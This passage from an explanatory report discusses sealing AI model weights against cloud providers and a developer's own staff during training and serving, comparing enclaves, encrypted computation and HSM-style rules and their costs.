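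The checks would have to allow for any order and any memory addresses an attacker might choose. Training makes this harder because some kernels must gather weights from other accelerators or prepare checkpoints. The rules could let those kernels send data only to a separate encryption routine that serves attested machines. Every new optimizer or number format would need new kernels and checks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may be harder for developers to implement, and nobody appears to have demonstrated it on a complete training program.

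### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and secure multiparty computation splits the numbers among several computers so that none of them holds the originals. A developer could in principle use either method to train a model without trusting an enclave. *OTRO* (2026) describes both as too slow for interactive serving, and training is more demanding because the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. No developer appears to have published a measured slowdown for training a frontier-sized model this way. Even a tenfold slowdown would stretch a 90-day run to two and a half years, and a thousandfold slowdown to nearly 250 years. Whoever held the decryption key could read the finished weights, so the developer would still have to protect the key from its own staff.

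### The cloud company and the developer's own staff

Sealing weights against a cloud company is much easier than sealing them against the people who train the model. *Tinfoil Enclaves* (Tinfoil, 2025) explains that enclaves were designed to keep out the cloud provider, but not the operator who runs the program inside. Tinfoil is an operator, so it publishes its code and lets customers check by attestation that the enclave is running that code. This works because the customer and the operator are different companies, and the customer can refuse to send data if the check fails.

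If a developer rents machines for a training run and wants to protect the weights only from the cloud company, the hardware must encrypt memory and links, and a key service outside the cloud company's control must check every machine. The developer's engineers can still keep a readable copy of the weights elsewhere, log in to the enclaves and install new code whenever they want.

If the developer also wants to exclude its own staff, it has to remove all of those privileges. In November 2026, for example, Tinfoil introduced Bunkers, enclaves that accept arbitrary commands and are meant for experiments, AI agents and interactive work. They can hide a researcher's work from the cloud company, but a researcher who can run any command on a readable model can also copy its weights.

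The extra restrictions depend little on the hardware, because a chip that encrypts links faster or isolates memory more strongly still cannot be used to check whether an engineer's request for new code is honest.

### Testing training against the rules of an HSM

The table applies to model weights the rules that a hardware security module (HSM) enforces for cryptographic keys. It assumes that the developer wants to exclude its own staff. "New hardware" means equipment still in development or just beginning to ship, such as encrypted racks joined by network cards inside the enclave.

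| Rule | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights are made inside | With new hardware | With new hardware, if pretraining was also sealed | Only if training was sealed; otherwise the developer must destroy every readable copy |
| Only fixed commands use the weights | By giving up frequent code changes | By giving up frequent changes to the trainer | Now |
| The weights move only to an attested peer | With new hardware | Now for copies sent to samplers; with new hardware for the trainer | Now |
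| Nobody reads the weights for debugging | By giving up some diagnoses | By giving up some diagnoses in the trainer | Now |
| The owner cannot override the seal | By giving up emergency access and sole control of code approval | By giving up the same powers | By giving up readable backups and sole control of updates |

These ratings assume that an attacker cannot extract secrets from the chips, but a capable physical attacker can extract them from current commercial enclaves.

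When ITX's control unit first powers on, it generates a random secret and then blocks later software from reading it, so even the manufacturer never learns it. A training enclave could likewise generate the random initial weights itself. The main obstacle is scale, because today's eight-GPU enclaves are too small to pretrain a trillion-weight model. Sealing inference alone cannot keep the weights secret from the start, because they come from training.

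For serving, the fixed command can simply run a user's text through the model. Pretraining could also have a fixed command that takes the next batch and performs one step. But engineers keep changing how the step works, and ByteDance's figures suggest that a complete ban on changes would be expensive.

Reinforcement learning has more parts that can change safely, because the tasks, the sandboxes and many of the graders don't need access to the weights. New learning methods still require changes to the trainer, and each change needs a review.

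Developers can already send weights only to attested machines, both to serve a model and to update the samplers in reinforcement learning, which get new copies from the trainer every few hours. This is much harder inside the trainer and in pretraining, where many groups of GPUs need fast encrypted connections at every step.

Debugging restrictions already affect engineers who use NVIDIA's enclaves. Asad and Grunseid found that a standard profiling tool stopped tracing the GPU's work in confidential mode, and that the usual GPU timer could report negative durations. NVIDIA restricts these functions to prevent leaks. The researchers could still measure total running time, but they had to switch on the GPU's debug mode to time individual commands, and that mode would have to stay off in a sealed run.

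Some research can continue without direct access. In June 2026, Tinfoil reported that the organisation Pour Demain had run interpretability tests on a model with 744 billion weights inside enclaves, without exposing the weights. Such tests can be slow because interpretability tools may have to send each command to the GPU separately, which Verma and Drean found added 25 to 35 percentage points to the overhead of generating text. Pour Demain also tested a finished model, so its results give little evidence about diagnosing a training run that is going wrong.

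The rule against overrides is the hardest to satisfy, because anyone who can approve a new program for the enclave can approve one that exports the weights. For inference, a developer could keep the decryption key inside the enclaves and permanently fix the list of approved programs, but the developer would then have no readable backup and no way to repair a flawed program.

A training run cannot easily work with a permanently fixed list of approved programs. Even if an outside organisation had to approve every new program, its reviewers and the developer's staff could still jointly approve one that exported the weights.
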